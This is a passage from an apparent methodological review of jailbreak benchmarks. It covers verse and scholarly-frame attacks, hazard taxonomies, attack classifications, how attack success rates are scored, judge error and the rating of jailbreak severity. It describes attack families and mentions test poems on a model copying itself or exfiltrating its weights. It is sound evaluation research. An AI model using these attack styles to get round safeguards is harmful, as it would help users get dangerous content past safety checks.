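Testers can also change a request's wording and its aim separately. Rewording a request without altering its aim should leave the decision the same, while keeping the wording but replacing a dangerous aim with a harmless one should change it. For the first test, *Guarding the Meaning* (2025), a study of guard models, measures the share of answers for which at least one paraphrase changes the safety label. The second test is also needed because a guard that labels everything unsafe would get a perfect score on the first.

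Readings of a model's internal state could help explain these failures. If the reading for harm stays high when a request is put in a new style but the model still complies, developers need to strengthen the link between detecting harm and refusing. If the reading falls, the model hasn't detected the harm, and strengthening that link won't help much. A model's own explanations are less reliable, since it can give a good reason for a refusal that had another cause.

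Even a model that understood every style perfectly could not always tell a security trainer from a fraudster. In such cases the model has to judge what its answer would make possible, and withholding dangerous help means refusing some honest users.

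## What risk categories measure and what they miss

Benchmarks sort their prompts into hazard categories because the harm an answer could do depends largely on its subject. AILuminate has 12 categories, so it is hard for a developer to neglect weapons or privacy without anyone noticing. But a prompt's category gives no information about how the prompt is worded.

### Subjects and styles as a grid

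The rows of the grid below are four hazard categories, and the columns are four ways of asking. The figures are the average attack success rates (ASRs) that Bisconti and colleagues measured on the original AILuminate prompts.

| Hazard category | Plain request | Verse | Story to analyse | Theological dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 8.07% | untested | untested | untested |
| Non-violent crimes | 10.75% | untested | untested | untested |
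| Indiscriminate weapons | 6.81% | untested | untested | untested |
| Suicide and self-harm | 8.34% | untested | untested | untested |

Running the rest of AILuminate would add eight risk categories but no new ways of asking. It would fill 12 of the 48 cells in the full grid, which covers only four of the many ways to ask.

The poetry study suggests that the first column doesn't predict the others, which makes the empty cells matter more. Sexual content had the second-highest ASR of the 12 hazards on the original prompts (11.90%) and the lowest in verse (36.54%). Privacy rose from sixth to first, at 52.78%. The rank correlation between the two columns is only about 0.26, where 1 would mean that the hazards came in the same order. Bisconti and colleagues write that the relative sensitivity of the categories stayed stable, but their table doesn't support this.

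In the MLCommons benchmark of October 2026, the method of attack made more difference to the share of unsafe answers than the subject of the request. Maple and colleagues found that, under attack, this share ranged from 14.78% to 22.66% across 11 hazards, a spread of about 8 points, and from 12.0% to 35.7% across kinds of attack, a spread of about 24 points.

Violent crimes had the lowest rate of unsafe answers on plain prompts, 1.56%, and the largest increase under attack, 15.11 percentage points. Maple and colleagues explain that the hazards models refuse most often have the most refusal behaviour to bypass. The large increase is partly arithmetic, because a rate near zero has more room to rise. The baseline is also uncertain, because it comes from three unsafe answers out of 192 (24 prompts on each of eight models).

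Even test results for every combination of hazard and jailbreak style would describe only the model tested. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, which presented the benchmark's 2025 draft, reports that the same tactic had very different effects on different systems.

### Two mappings from hazards to EU risks

The Code names four systemic risks: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks. Icaro Lab used these headings in both the poetry study and the *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, but the two papers differ in how they assign each AILuminate hazard to a risk.

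| AILuminate hazard | Bisconti and colleagues (poetry) | Galisai and colleagues (humanities) |
|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate weapons | CBRN | CBRN |
| Privacy | Cyber offence; loss of control ("partial") | Cyber offence |
| Intellectual property | Cyber offence; loss of control ("weak") | Cyber offence |
| Violent crimes | Cyber offence | Harmful manipulation |
| Non-violent crimes | Cyber offence | Harmful manipulation |
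| Hate, defamation, sexual content, specialised advice, sex-related crimes, self-harm, child sexual exploitation | Harmful manipulation | Harmful manipulation |

The papers have seven authors in common and appeared five months apart, but neither explains its choices. The choices affect the results. In the humanities benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 has an ASR of 26.3% for cyber offence. Adding the two crime categories, as the poetry paper does, would lower that to about 18% and raise Llama 4 Scout's rate from 62.8% to about 70%, even though both models' responses would be the same.

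The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the Code's definitions, and both mappings fit them badly. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Requests for someone's home address or a pirated book don't test for that, so Galisai and colleagues were right to drop the heading.

The poetry study does include four hand-written poems on loss of control, with an average ASR of 68%. They cover subjects such as a model copying itself or smuggling out its own parameters. These poems are more relevant, but they test whether a model will help a user bring about such a situation. Testers can find out whether the model would itself resist control only by watching what it does when it has tools and a chance to evade oversight.

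Cyber offence in the Code means large-scale, sophisticated attacks on computer systems, including critical infrastructure. Some non-violent crimes, such as hacking, fit this definition, which partly supports the poetry paper's mapping, but most violent crimes do not. Both papers also count privacy and intellectual property hazards as cyber offence, though these mostly concern other things. The humanities benchmark's average of 56.46% for cyber offence is therefore weak evidence about cyber attacks. The six hand-written poems on malware, password cracking and similar subjects fit the definition much better, but they are a very small sample.

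### Why defamation and self-harm prompts don't measure mass manipulation

Harmful manipulation is the worst fit. The Code defines it as strategically distorting beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. The Code also specifically mentions influence over many turns of conversation, which a single-turn test can't detect.

A typical defamation prompt asks for a false and damaging claim about one person. The standard that Maple and colleagues use treats the finished text as the harm in this category and in hate, privacy, intellectual property and sexual content, so the judge doesn't have to consider whether the text would persuade anyone or how many people would read it. A self-harm prompt is even further from the definition, because the person in danger is usually the user and no one is trying to change a population's beliefs.

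A model could refuse every prompt of both kinds and still write thousands of personalised messages for a disinformation campaign, if each message looked like ordinary political persuasion. Another model might write libel on request but not be persuasive enough to sway an election. To measure the risk in the Code, testers would have to test whether a model helps plan such a campaign and whether its messages change people's minds.

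Even the hand-written poems on manipulation only partly fit the definition. The poem on deceiving the public about health (60% attack success rate) matches it, but the one on psychological abuse (24%) concerns harm to an individual.

Most AILuminate hazards fit better in an appendix to the Code, which gives examples that developers can draw on when looking for further systemic risks. These include risks to privacy and public mental health, and risks from hateful or false content and child sexual abuse material. However, a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale, and a single libellous paragraph meets none of these conditions.

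Galisai and colleagues describe their categories only as inspired by the Code, which is fair. But they see a hint of "generalized governance failure" in how close the three averages are: 57.47% for CBRN, 56.46% for cyber offence and 54.71% for manipulation. The manipulation average was almost bound to be close to the overall rate of about 55%, because it combines 12 of the benchmark's 15 hazard columns.

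Such a broad average also hides large differences. Grok 4.1 Fast has an attack success rate of 57.1% for manipulation, which combines 80.5% for election advice with 14.6% for child sexual exploitation.

### What category results can still show

Indiscriminate weapons is the only hazard that clearly matches its EU heading, although AILuminate also includes explosives, which the Code's definition doesn't mention. In the humanities benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave no unsafe answers to the rewritten weapons prompts, while six models had an ASR above 85%: DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large, Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GLM 5 Turbo.

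The percentages imply about 45 weapons prompts per model. A model that fails on 6.4% of such prompts would still pass all 45 about one time in twenty, so a 0% failure rate doesn't establish that either Claude model is immune. But chance can't explain the difference between 0% and 85%. All the models faced the same five kinds of disguise, so a developer can evidently make a model keep refusing requests on one dangerous subject even when they are written in unfamiliar styles.

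That protection didn't extend to every subject, as Opus 4.6 still had an ASR of 34.8% for financial advice and 29.2% for intellectual property. Extra safeguards aimed at weapons would explain this pattern better than a general ability to recognise harmful intent. Concentrating on weapons is reasonable because the possible harm is so much greater, but it means a good weapons score doesn't show how well a model resists jailbreaks in other categories.

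An overall score can't replace a weapons score. GPT-5.4 Mini did slightly better than Claude Haiku 4.5 overall but much worse on weapons, at 33.3% against 8.9%. A regulator concerned about mass casualties should give more weight to the weapons score.

Smaller differences between individual models within a hazard category are mostly noise. With 45 prompts and an ASR of 50%, the margin of error is about 15 points either way. Galisai and colleagues publish their hazard table without margins. MLCommons, by contrast, withheld results for individual models by hazard because it had only 24 original prompts per category and its judge made too many errors to support reliable margins.

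Even a precise weapons score would measure only part of the risk. The Code covers help that significantly lowers the barriers to an attack or increases its impact, but the judges in the humanities benchmark looked for harmful instructions or technical details, which could include material that a determined attacker would find easily.

### Classifying attacks instead of harms

If hazard categories can't describe the columns of the grid, a list of attacks might. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, proposed one such list for a benchmark now called JailbreakRadar. They sorted 17 attacks by whether the attacker changes the original question and, if so, how the attacker produces the new version. This gave six classes:

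- human-based attacks, which use jailbreak prompts that people have shared online;
- obfuscation-based attacks, which encode, translate or break up the question;
- heuristic-based attacks, in which a program mutates existing jailbreaks and keeps the successful ones;
- feedback-based attacks, in which a program revises a prompt according to the target's responses;
- fine-tuning-based attacks, in which the attacker trains a separate model to write jailbreaks;
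- parameter-based attacks, which leave the question alone and change the settings that control how the model generates text.

Chu and colleagues ran the attacks on eight models with 160 questions, ten in each of 16 categories of prohibited content. Heuristic attacks usually worked well and transferred between models, but even lightweight defences blocked them completely because their prompts resembled one another. The success rates are now dated, since the models included GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. They may also be less reliable than those from other benchmarks, because Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, found that JailbreakRadar's judging method agreed with human labels noticeably less than the best of six methods did.

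Sorting attacks by how someone produces them helps a defender estimate the skill and access an attacker needs, but it is less helpful for finding untested styles. A human-written poem would probably count as human-based, while a similar poem from DeepSeek-R1 might count as obfuscation, even though the target model would receive much the same text.

In the MLCommons classification of February 2026, Maple and colleagues sort attacks into four families by what the prompt does. Perturbation changes spelling or wording but keeps the meaning. Encoding abuse hides the request in another representation or a rigid format. Overt carriers openly use override commands, roles or templates. Composition and ordering covers the arrangement of harmless and harmful parts within a prompt. The families contain eight categories and 17 specific mechanisms.

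This is closer to what a test of styles needs, but the categories are still coarse. The October benchmark could claim to cover all eight categories with only one attack from each. If harmful verse counts as paraphrase, a benchmark could cover that category by swapping a few words for synonyms, without testing any verse. In the October results, both perturbation categories had average rates below 15%, far lower than the rate for verse in the poetry study. The two studies used different models and judges, but a reader who took those averages as an estimate for verse could be badly misled.

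*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) instead sorts the same attacks by the training weakness they exploit, such as mismatched generalisation or competing objectives. It puts attacks that exploit more than one weakness into a "mixed" class, which would include the five scholarly frames.

In the red-teaming challenge analysed in *Guarding the Guardrails*, impersonation and fictional scenarios appeared in 51% of the adversarial conversations, but another family of attacks had the highest success rate, at 17.2%. A list based on how often people use each attack would therefore give too little weight to some effective ones. The study's seven families also didn't cover direct requests with no technique or attacks that rely mainly on machine-optimised triggers, so each of these has a separate label.

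### Whether a list of attacks can be complete

The top-level classes of a classification can cover every attack simply because of how they are defined. For example, every attack either changes the original question or leaves it alone, but that division gives a tester almost no guidance on what to try. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (2023) similarly derives its broad categories from first principles, but describes its subtypes as based on observed jailbreaks.

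The detailed levels of the MLCommons list may also miss new attacks. Maple and colleagues searched publications and public collections from 2015 to 2025, drafted a hierarchy and revised it until every attack they had collected fitted exactly one mechanism. This tests completeness only against known attacks, and they acknowledge that listing every possible attack is infeasible.

Attacks that combine mechanisms make the problem worse. Seventeen mechanisms give 136 possible pairs, even ignoring order, length and subject. The MLCommons scheme classifies a combined attack by its dominant mechanism and leaves out attacks that don't have one. This makes counting easier, but it excludes some of the attacks a skilled person would be most likely to try, because Wei and colleagues found in 2023 that combining techniques was more effective.

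Styles are even harder to list than mechanisms. Verse alone includes ballads, riddles and rap, and a writer can always invent a new genre. A finite list therefore can't establish whether a model will refuse a harmful request in every style, but it can show which columns of the grid are empty.

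## How attacks are scored and when success rates can be compared

A tester fills each cell of that grid with an attack success rate (ASR). Two rates can differ even when the models are equally safe, because one tester allowed more attempts, chose easier requests or used a judge that makes more mistakes on one kind of answer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out when such a comparison is sound.

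### What a success rate estimates

An ASR describes only the answers that a tester collected. People who quote one usually want to make a wider claim, such as that one model is safer than another. For that purpose the ASR is an estimate of something nobody can observe directly, the probability that a certain kind of attack succeeds. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, a tester has to specify three things to give that probability a definite meaning:

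- the success criterion, meaning which answers count as harmful in the view of an expert who applies the policy perfectly;
- the distribution of harmful goals, meaning the range of requests that the test prompts represent;
- the attack conditions, meaning what the attacker knows, what they can do and spend, and how the target system is set up.

A fair comparison of attack success rates requires conceptual coherence and measurement validity. Conceptual coherence means that the two underlying probabilities would support the claim if they were known exactly. For example, comparing two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under an old one wouldn't show which drug is better, however many patients took part. Measurement validity means that the prompts and the judge measure those probabilities accurately. A larger sample reduces random error but can't fix a failure of either kind.

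### One attempt or the best of several

The number of attempts is an easy condition to overlook. Suppose an attack has a 5% chance of success each time, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^10 ≈ 0.40.

For the same attack on the same model, a study that sends each request once would report a 5% success rate, and a study that sends each request ten times and counts any success would report 40%.

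If the 5% success rate for a single attempt is only an average over many requests, ten attempts could succeed on at most 40% of them. If the model always answers the same one in twenty requests and never answers the others, the rate stays at 5% after ten attempts. Readers therefore need results for individual requests to convert between single-attempt and ten-attempt rates.

Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in well-known research. Huang, Gupta and colleagues had reported that changing the settings that control a model's randomness achieved an ASR of 89% on Llama 2 13B, compared with 31% for machine-optimised strings. But they collected 392 answers per request for their own method and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, while they collected only one answer for the older method. With 392 attempts, even a 1% chance per attempt gives at least one success 98% of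 the time.

When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated part of the experiment, the ASR for a single attempt stayed at about 20% except at the most random settings. The ASR for the best of 49 attempts rose as the settings became more random, because more requests had at least a small chance of success. Most of the apparent advantage therefore came from the extra attempts.

They also sent each of the 160 plain requests from Chu and colleagues' benchmark, without a jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B 50 times at a very random setting, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of the benchmark's 17 jailbreaks had an ASR of 88% on that model, with about 50 attempts per request, and most were below 60%. The comparison is rough because the judges weren't identical, but a study that allows many attempts with a jailbreak should allow just as many with the plain request.

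The verse and humanities studies sent each prompt once, whether plain or rewritten, so extra attempts can't explain the gaps in success rate between the two versions. A user who only resent the plain prompts would need at least seven attempts per request to match the 43% ASR of automated verse, and at least 21 to match the scholarly frames. Panda and Rai's results by model are harder to defend, because they probably compare eleven toned versions with one original.

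Some test organisations clearly state how many attempts their success rates are based on. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers safeguards against chemical and biological misuse in 54 models, labels each figure as the chance of a break within one attempt. FAR.AI instead counts universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that draw unsafe answers to at least three-quarters of requests. A model could therefore give unsafe answers to half of all requests under every attack and still have no universal jailbreaks. The press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) states that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "did not fail once", but it reports only that no attack on them reached the three-quarters threshold.

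Success rates can also be compared only when the attackers have similar skill. In the same tests, 63 of 1,000 randomly assembled attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal jailbreaks, compared with 385 of 500 attacks guided by an expert.

### Which requests, and which systems

A study's test prompts may not represent the harmful goals it claims to cover. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten "political activities" prompts in Chu and colleagues' set, which had an ASR above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one prompt, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. The adult-content prompts included a request for tips on using dating apps. A high ASR on such prompts mostly shows that the models answer ordinary questions.

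FAR.AI's *ClearHarm* criticizes other benchmarks for the same reason and offers a set of unambiguously harmful questions, mainly about weapons. Attacks succeeded less often on it than on StrongREJECT or SORRY-Bench. An ASR from one benchmark therefore can't be substituted for one from another, even for the same attack and model.

Ambiguous prompts distort results less when a study compares plain and rewritten versions of the same requests, because the ambiguity affects both versions. The gap between the two success rates may still be accurate even if both rates are too high. This doesn't apply to comparisons between hazard categories, which use different requests. If the privacy prompts are milder than the prompts about sexual content, models may answer more of them without being especially vulnerable on privacy.

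The systems under test can differ too. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that tests closed models through their developers' services but runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers, because a motivated attacker would use them that way. This is a sensible way to compare what attackers can get, but it doesn't show which developer trained its model better. The index also scores refusals rather than harmful answers, so subtracting its refusal rate from 100% doesn't give an ASR.

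### What judge errors do to a rate

Even with identical prompts and conditions, the judge can create a difference. Let a be the true share of harmful answers, d the share of harmful answers that the judge detects, and f its false-alarm rate, the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. The rate that a study will report, on average, is

measured ASR = d × a + f × (1 − a).

Suppose 10% of answers are truly harmful, both for plain prompts and for literary ones, and the judge detects 95% of them. Its false-alarm rate is 5% on answers to plain prompts and 25% on answers to literary prompts. The measured rates are

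plain: 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.14

literary: 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.32.

The study would report that literary prompts more than double the ASR, although they made no difference.

Judges are likely to raise more false alarms on literary prompts. Most safe answers to plain prompts are short refusals, which are easy to recognise. A safe answer to a poem may be a long discussion of ovens and spindles, and a judge may be unable to tell what it is really about.

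Two models with the same true attack success rate can get different measured rates even if the judge is equally accurate on both. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which both models have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The judge misses more harmful answers from the first model and wrongly flags more harmless answers from the second, so the measured rates are 46% and 60%.

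The choice of judge can change which model appears safer. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack by Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion that had success rates of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet according to a judge that followed simple rules, but 64% and 36% according to a judge based on ChatGPT. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each model and each jailbreak method, which studies rarely do.

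### The judges in the verse and humanities studies

In the verse study, Bisconti and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking as judges. Five people checked 600 of the answers and gave 2,100 labels in all. The paper reports "strong agreement" between them and the judges but gives no figure, and it doesn't separate errors on verse from errors on prose.

The team probably has the data to do this. It says it spread the sample across models, hazard categories and prompt types, and 25 models, 12 hazards and two prompt types make exactly 600 combinations. If the 600 sampled answers were spread evenly, 300 would be to plain prompts and 300 to verse, enough to estimate a rough false-alarm rate for each. According to the introduction, the human check covered 5% of all outputs, but 600 out of 60,000 is 1%.

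The paper acknowledges that model judges tend to label too many answers unsafe, but argues that its own attack success rates are probably a lower bound because its labelling was conservative. That doesn't follow without error rates, especially since the scoring guide counts "compliant engagement with a harmful request" as unsafe. An answer that goes along with the poem's request but contains nothing useful could therefore count as a successful attack.

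Galisai and colleagues also used three judges in the humanities benchmark: GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. They published the judge's instructions but no comparison of the judges' verdicts with human labels. The instructions have three features that could raise the measured ASR on rewritten prompts.

The most obvious is that they tell the judge to mark an answer as unsafe when it is unsure. This should have little effect on plain prompts, where few answers are in doubt, and the plain ASR of only 3.84% is consistent with this. It could have much more effect on a long reconstruction of a theological debate.

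The judge also receives only the answer, so it can't check whether the answer serves the original harmful aim or whether the dangerous details were already in the prompt. It may also be unable to tell whether an accusation concerns a real person or a fictional character. Hiding the prompt prevents the disguise from influencing the judge directly, but giving the judge the original plain request instead of the disguised one would have done this too.

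Finally, the definition of a safe answer is too narrow. A safe answer has to meet every item on a list, which includes refusing the harmful request "explicitly or implicitly" and either offering a legitimate alternative or explaining the problem. A model that missed the hidden request and wrote an innocent essay on theology would do none of these. The essay wouldn't meet the definition of an unsafe answer either, so the judge might treat it as uncertain and mark it unsafe. The verse study's scoring guide is better here because it explicitly counts general remarks about a poem as safe.

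Both teams say that people reviewed answers on which no two of the three judges agreed. When three judges choose between two labels, at least two always agree, so this rule can apply only when a judge fails to give a usable label.

In each study, all three judges were also among the models tested, and one of them had rewritten the prompts. A judge might be lenient toward answers that resemble its own, which would lower its ASR as a tested model. The model that rewrote the prompts might also find its own disguises easier to interpret, which would raise its ASR. The majority vote limits the effect of leniency, because one judge can change the result only when the other two disagree.

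The results don't settle whether judges were lenient toward their own responses. In the verse study, each judge had a lower ASR in verse than its closest relatives among the tested models. For instance, GPT-OSS-120B had 9%, while the smaller GPT-OSS-20B had 23%. Leniency would produce that pattern, but so could differences in size or reasoning. In the humanities benchmark, DeepSeek-V3.2 was a judge and did slightly worse than DeepSeek-R1, which wasn't. Judges from outside the set of tested models would have avoided the question.

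### How well automated judges agree with people

Mu (September 2026) gives some idea of the error rates to expect by comparing six automated judging methods with human labels on two sets of answers. Five methods prompt a general language model, and Mu used the same model for all five so that any differences between them would come from the method. The sixth, HarmBench's judge, is a model trained specifically for the task.

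One dataset has 400 answers from four older models, including refusals. The other has 330 answers from GPT-4o mini and leaves out refusals. People judged 73 of those 330 answers (22%) to be successful attacks, whereas counting every non-refusal as a success would have given a rate of 100%.

JADES, which breaks the harmful question into parts and scores the answer on each, did best on both datasets. Its verdicts matched the human labels on 92.3% and 95.2% of answers, with false-alarm rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. StrongREJECT, which first checks for a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the answer is, came second. JailbreakBench and JailbreakRadar, whose judges give a single overall verdict, did noticeably worse.

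JailbreakBench was 85.5% accurate on the non-refusals, but only 64.7% of the answers it labelled as successes really were. Its published scores imply that it labelled 85 answers as successes, 30 of them wrongly, and missed 18 real successes. These errors partly cancelled out, so its measured ASR was 26%, not far from the true 22%. Errors of the same size could badly distort a comparison between two attacks if one attack's errors were mostly false successes and the other's were mostly missed successes.

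The study's two datasets are limited to English and to older attacks and target models. They include past-tense questions and nested fiction, but no verse or scholarly exercises. Each dataset comes from a team that also proposed one of the six methods, which may have given that method an advantage. But JADES did best even on the dataset from a competing method's team, so its lead is probably real.

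All six methods receive the original harmful question along with the answer. The judges in the humanities benchmark didn't receive the question, so there is no reason to assume they were as accurate.

### How much of the gap could be scoring error

Rearranging the formula gives the true rate for any assumed judge errors:

a = (measured ASR − f) ÷ (d − f).

The table applies this to both studies. It assumes that the judges detected 95% of harmful answers throughout and had a false-alarm rate of 2% on plain prompts. For several models, the false-alarm rate on plain prompts can't have been much higher, because their measured plain ASRs, which include false alarms, were only about 1% or 2%.

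| False-alarm rate on rewritten prompts | Corrected gap, verse (measured: 35 points) | Corrected gap, humanities (measured: 52 points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 38 points | 56 points |
| 10% | 32 points | 52 points |
| 25% | 19 points | 42 points |
| 40% | −1 point | 27 points |

If the judges were equally accurate on both kinds of prompt, the true gaps would be slightly larger than the reported ones, because the judges missed some harmful answers. Scoring error could explain the whole verse gap only if the judges marked about 39% of safe answers to poems as harmful. To explain the whole humanities gap, they would have to mark about 55% of safe answers as harmful.

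Errors that large are unlikely in the verse study. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a measured ASR of 0.60% in verse, so the judges can't have wrongly flagged more than about 0.6% of its safe answers. But those answers may have been mostly clear refusals, which are easier to judge than the replies of a model that discusses the poem. Better evidence comes from Sorokoletova and colleagues' later experiment on Qwen3-14B, in which people checked all the answers and the gap was still 36 points. These reviewers presumably shared the lab's broad idea of what counts as unsafe, but they would have caught simple misreadings.

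Scoring error therefore probably accounts for only a few points of the 35-point gap in the verse study. Even a false-alarm rate of 25%, close to the 29.7% that Goel and colleagues found for the draft MLCommons judge under attack, would explain less than half of the gap.

The humanities figure is less certain, since the instructions favour the unsafe label and no human check is available. A reasonable allowance is a false-alarm rate of 25%, which would remove about 10 of the 52 points. The rate probably varied by subject. The judges marked no weapons answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Opus 4.6 as unsafe, so they weren't flagging everything in a strange style. They may have been less reliable on subjects such as financial advice, where harmless and harmful answers look alike.

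The same uncertainty affects comparisons between the two studies, such as Claude Haiku 4.5's results in verse and in the scholarly frames (25.5%). Scoring error could explain the whole difference if the humanities judges flagged a quarter of the model's safe answers. That error rate seems too high, because the model's measured ASR was only 8.9% on weapons and 6.7% on child sexual exploitation, but the real difference may be smaller than it looks. The overall averages of 43% for verse and 56% for scholarly frames are even weaker evidence that scholarly frames work better, since the models, judges and scoring instructions all differed between the studies.

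### Whether the answer serves the original aim

The table corrects only for answers the judge misreads, not for prompt rewrites that change the request. In Chouldechova and colleagues' terms, such rewrites change the distribution of harmful goals, so the ASRs for the plain and rewritten prompts no longer measure success at the same task.

Bisconti and colleagues checked only that each poem kept its hazard category, which is too coarse a test. A request for a particular person's address and a request for general advice on finding people both concern privacy, but the second is much easier to answer safely or to justify. They concede that turning prose into verse inevitably changes the meaning somewhat. Galisai and colleagues also set out to keep the goal and its hazard label fixed, but their judges never saw the original request, so they couldn't detect a change of goal.

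A better check would be to give the rewritten prompts to people who haven't seen the originals and ask them to state in plain words what each user wants. Other people could then compare those statements with the original requests. This would also identify disguises so obscure that no reader can find the harmful aim.

An answer can match the original aim and still be useless because it is vague, wrong or freely available elsewhere. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark of more than 1,000 expert-written adversarial prompts on national security and public safety, has a separate scoring guide for each prompt, so its panel of model judges can check for the specific information that would make an answer dangerous. Writing these guides takes far more work than writing one general instruction, but it produces a much more meaningful success rate.

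Even with a detailed scoring guide, evaluators can't tell whether an attacker gained anything unless they compare the answer with what the attacker could already do.

### Rating a jailbreak by what it adds

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed a way to make that comparison in November 2026. Its Jailbreak Rating Framework rates the seriousness of a particular jailbreak, much as the security industry rates software flaws. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, it gives four scores from 0 to 3:

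| Score | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models and tools | About as capable as the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target only | Works across at least two unrelated kinds of cyber attack without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | A highly skilled person has to steer it | A novice can start an automated attack with little effort |
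| Ease of discovery | Requires large spending, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The capability scores measure severity, the other two measure likelihood, and together they produce an overall rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most because it limits how low or high the overall rating can go. A jailbreak that helps someone flood a website with traffic may score zero on capability gain, since criminals already sell that service.

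The framework resembles a draft Anthropic published in July 2026. In that draft, a score of zero for capability gain ends the rating. The draft also lowers this score if only some outputs work and the attacker needs expertise to pick them out. Such a rule would address a weakness of the verse and humanities studies, which counted every unsafe answer equally.

An ASR can't be converted into any of the Forum's four scores. Verse would score high for discovery because the method is public, and probably for scope too. But nobody has measured how much the answers to harmful poems add to what an attacker can already find, so the decisive score is unknown, and an attack with a 43% ASR could be rated either trivial or severe.

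Ratings from different years aren't directly comparable, because jailbreaks are rated against what other tools can do, and those tools improve. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw before any other tool could would have been rated severe. The same model behavior would score zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw.

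The moving baseline also means that one company's weak safeguards can make another company's jailbreak look minor, because breaking the better-protected model gives an attacker little if a capable competitor already answers the same requests. This is a fair estimate of the added risk but a poor reason to leave the weakness in place, since every developer could point to the others' weak safeguards. The Forum partly guards against this by stressing that a score of zero doesn't mean a jailbreak is harmless and that developers should still handle it under their usual policies.

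The framework is new and unfinished, and the Forum advises against relying on it before comments close on 21 December 2026. Kumari confirms in *Explained* that it covers only cyber misuse, so it could rate the six hand-written poems on cyber attacks but very little of AILuminate. Extending it to biological or chemical weapons would be fairly natural, because the main question there is also what an attacker gains. Defamation and encouragement of self-harm can hurt someone without giving anybody a new capability, so rating them would require a different leading score.

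## Designing tests that cover more kinds of attack

An accurate success rate describes only the attacks in the test. A tester can learn about others by pairing plain requests with rewritten versions, keeping some styles secret, having a program search for new attacks, or asking people to find them. The first two methods give the most reliable measurements because the tester controls what changes between prompts. Programs and human attackers can find more kinds of attack, but their results are harder to turn into a meaningful success rate.

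### Plain, rewritten and harmless versions of each request

The best way to measure the effect of a jailbreak style is to write four prompts for every request. The table shows what each prompt measures.

| | Plain wording | New style |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Baseline attack success rate (ASR) | ASR of the stylistic attack |
| Similar harmless request | Ordinary over-refusal | Over-refusal in that style |

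The difference across the top row, which MLCommons reports as a resilience gap, measures how the style affects harmful help. The difference across the bottom row measures the style's effect on over-refusal and would reveal a model that refuses every sonnet.

Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 12 of 300 plain requests and to 60 of the same requests in a new style, a gap of 16 percentage points. Because the requests are paired, the tester can also see which ones changed. Perhaps 8 succeeded both ways, 52 only in the new style and 4 only in plain wording. The 95% margin of error for the gap depends on the requests that changed:

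1.96 × √(52 + 4 − (52 − 4)² ÷ 300) ÷ 300 ≈ 0.045,

or 4.5 points either way. The four requests that succeeded only in plain wording are worth reading. The model may have misunderstood the rewritten version, the rewriting may have lost the harmful aim, or the judge may have made a mistake. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends the same kind of question-by-question comparison for two models.

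The gap is meaningful only if both versions ask for the same thing. Testers can make this easier by choosing original requests that are harmful whatever the stated purpose. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind FAR.AI's leaderboard, introduces a set of 180 such requests called DeepHarm. Two outside experts rated each request for scientific plausibility, harm beyond ordinary uses, and whether someone could make it sound innocent without changing its content. A question about how to get a gun for attacking a crowd would fail the last test, because removing the stated purpose leaves an ordinary question about getting a gun.

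This largely avoids the ambiguity of Golchin and Wetter's rewritings, but it works only for some subjects. The experts partly disagreed about chemistry and explosives, where legitimate industry uses many of the same procedures. Fraud and harassment are harder still, because the same message can be a crime or a training example.

The harmless prompts in a test need as much care as the harmful ones. Scale AI's Fortress benchmark pairs every adversarial prompt with a harmless one and reports both a risk score and an over-refusal score. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) uses similar pairs to study what happens when a request is moved to a Korean setting. It replaces American places and institutions with Korean equivalents, and adapts the scoring questions along with the prompt so that both versions still ask for equivalent help. Its harmless prompts share keywords or topics with the harmful ones, but they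 don't have to be written in the same style. In a test of stylistic attacks, the style should match too, so a harmful request framed as a theological dispute should be paired with a harmless theological dispute.

Most existing over-refusal sets don't include harmless prompts in the same styles as the attacks. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) combines 2,000 adversarial prompts with separate sets of harmless prompts that look toxic or contain alarming words. The harmless sets can show that a model overreacts to vocabulary, but a model could answer all of them and still refuse every harmless request written as a poem.

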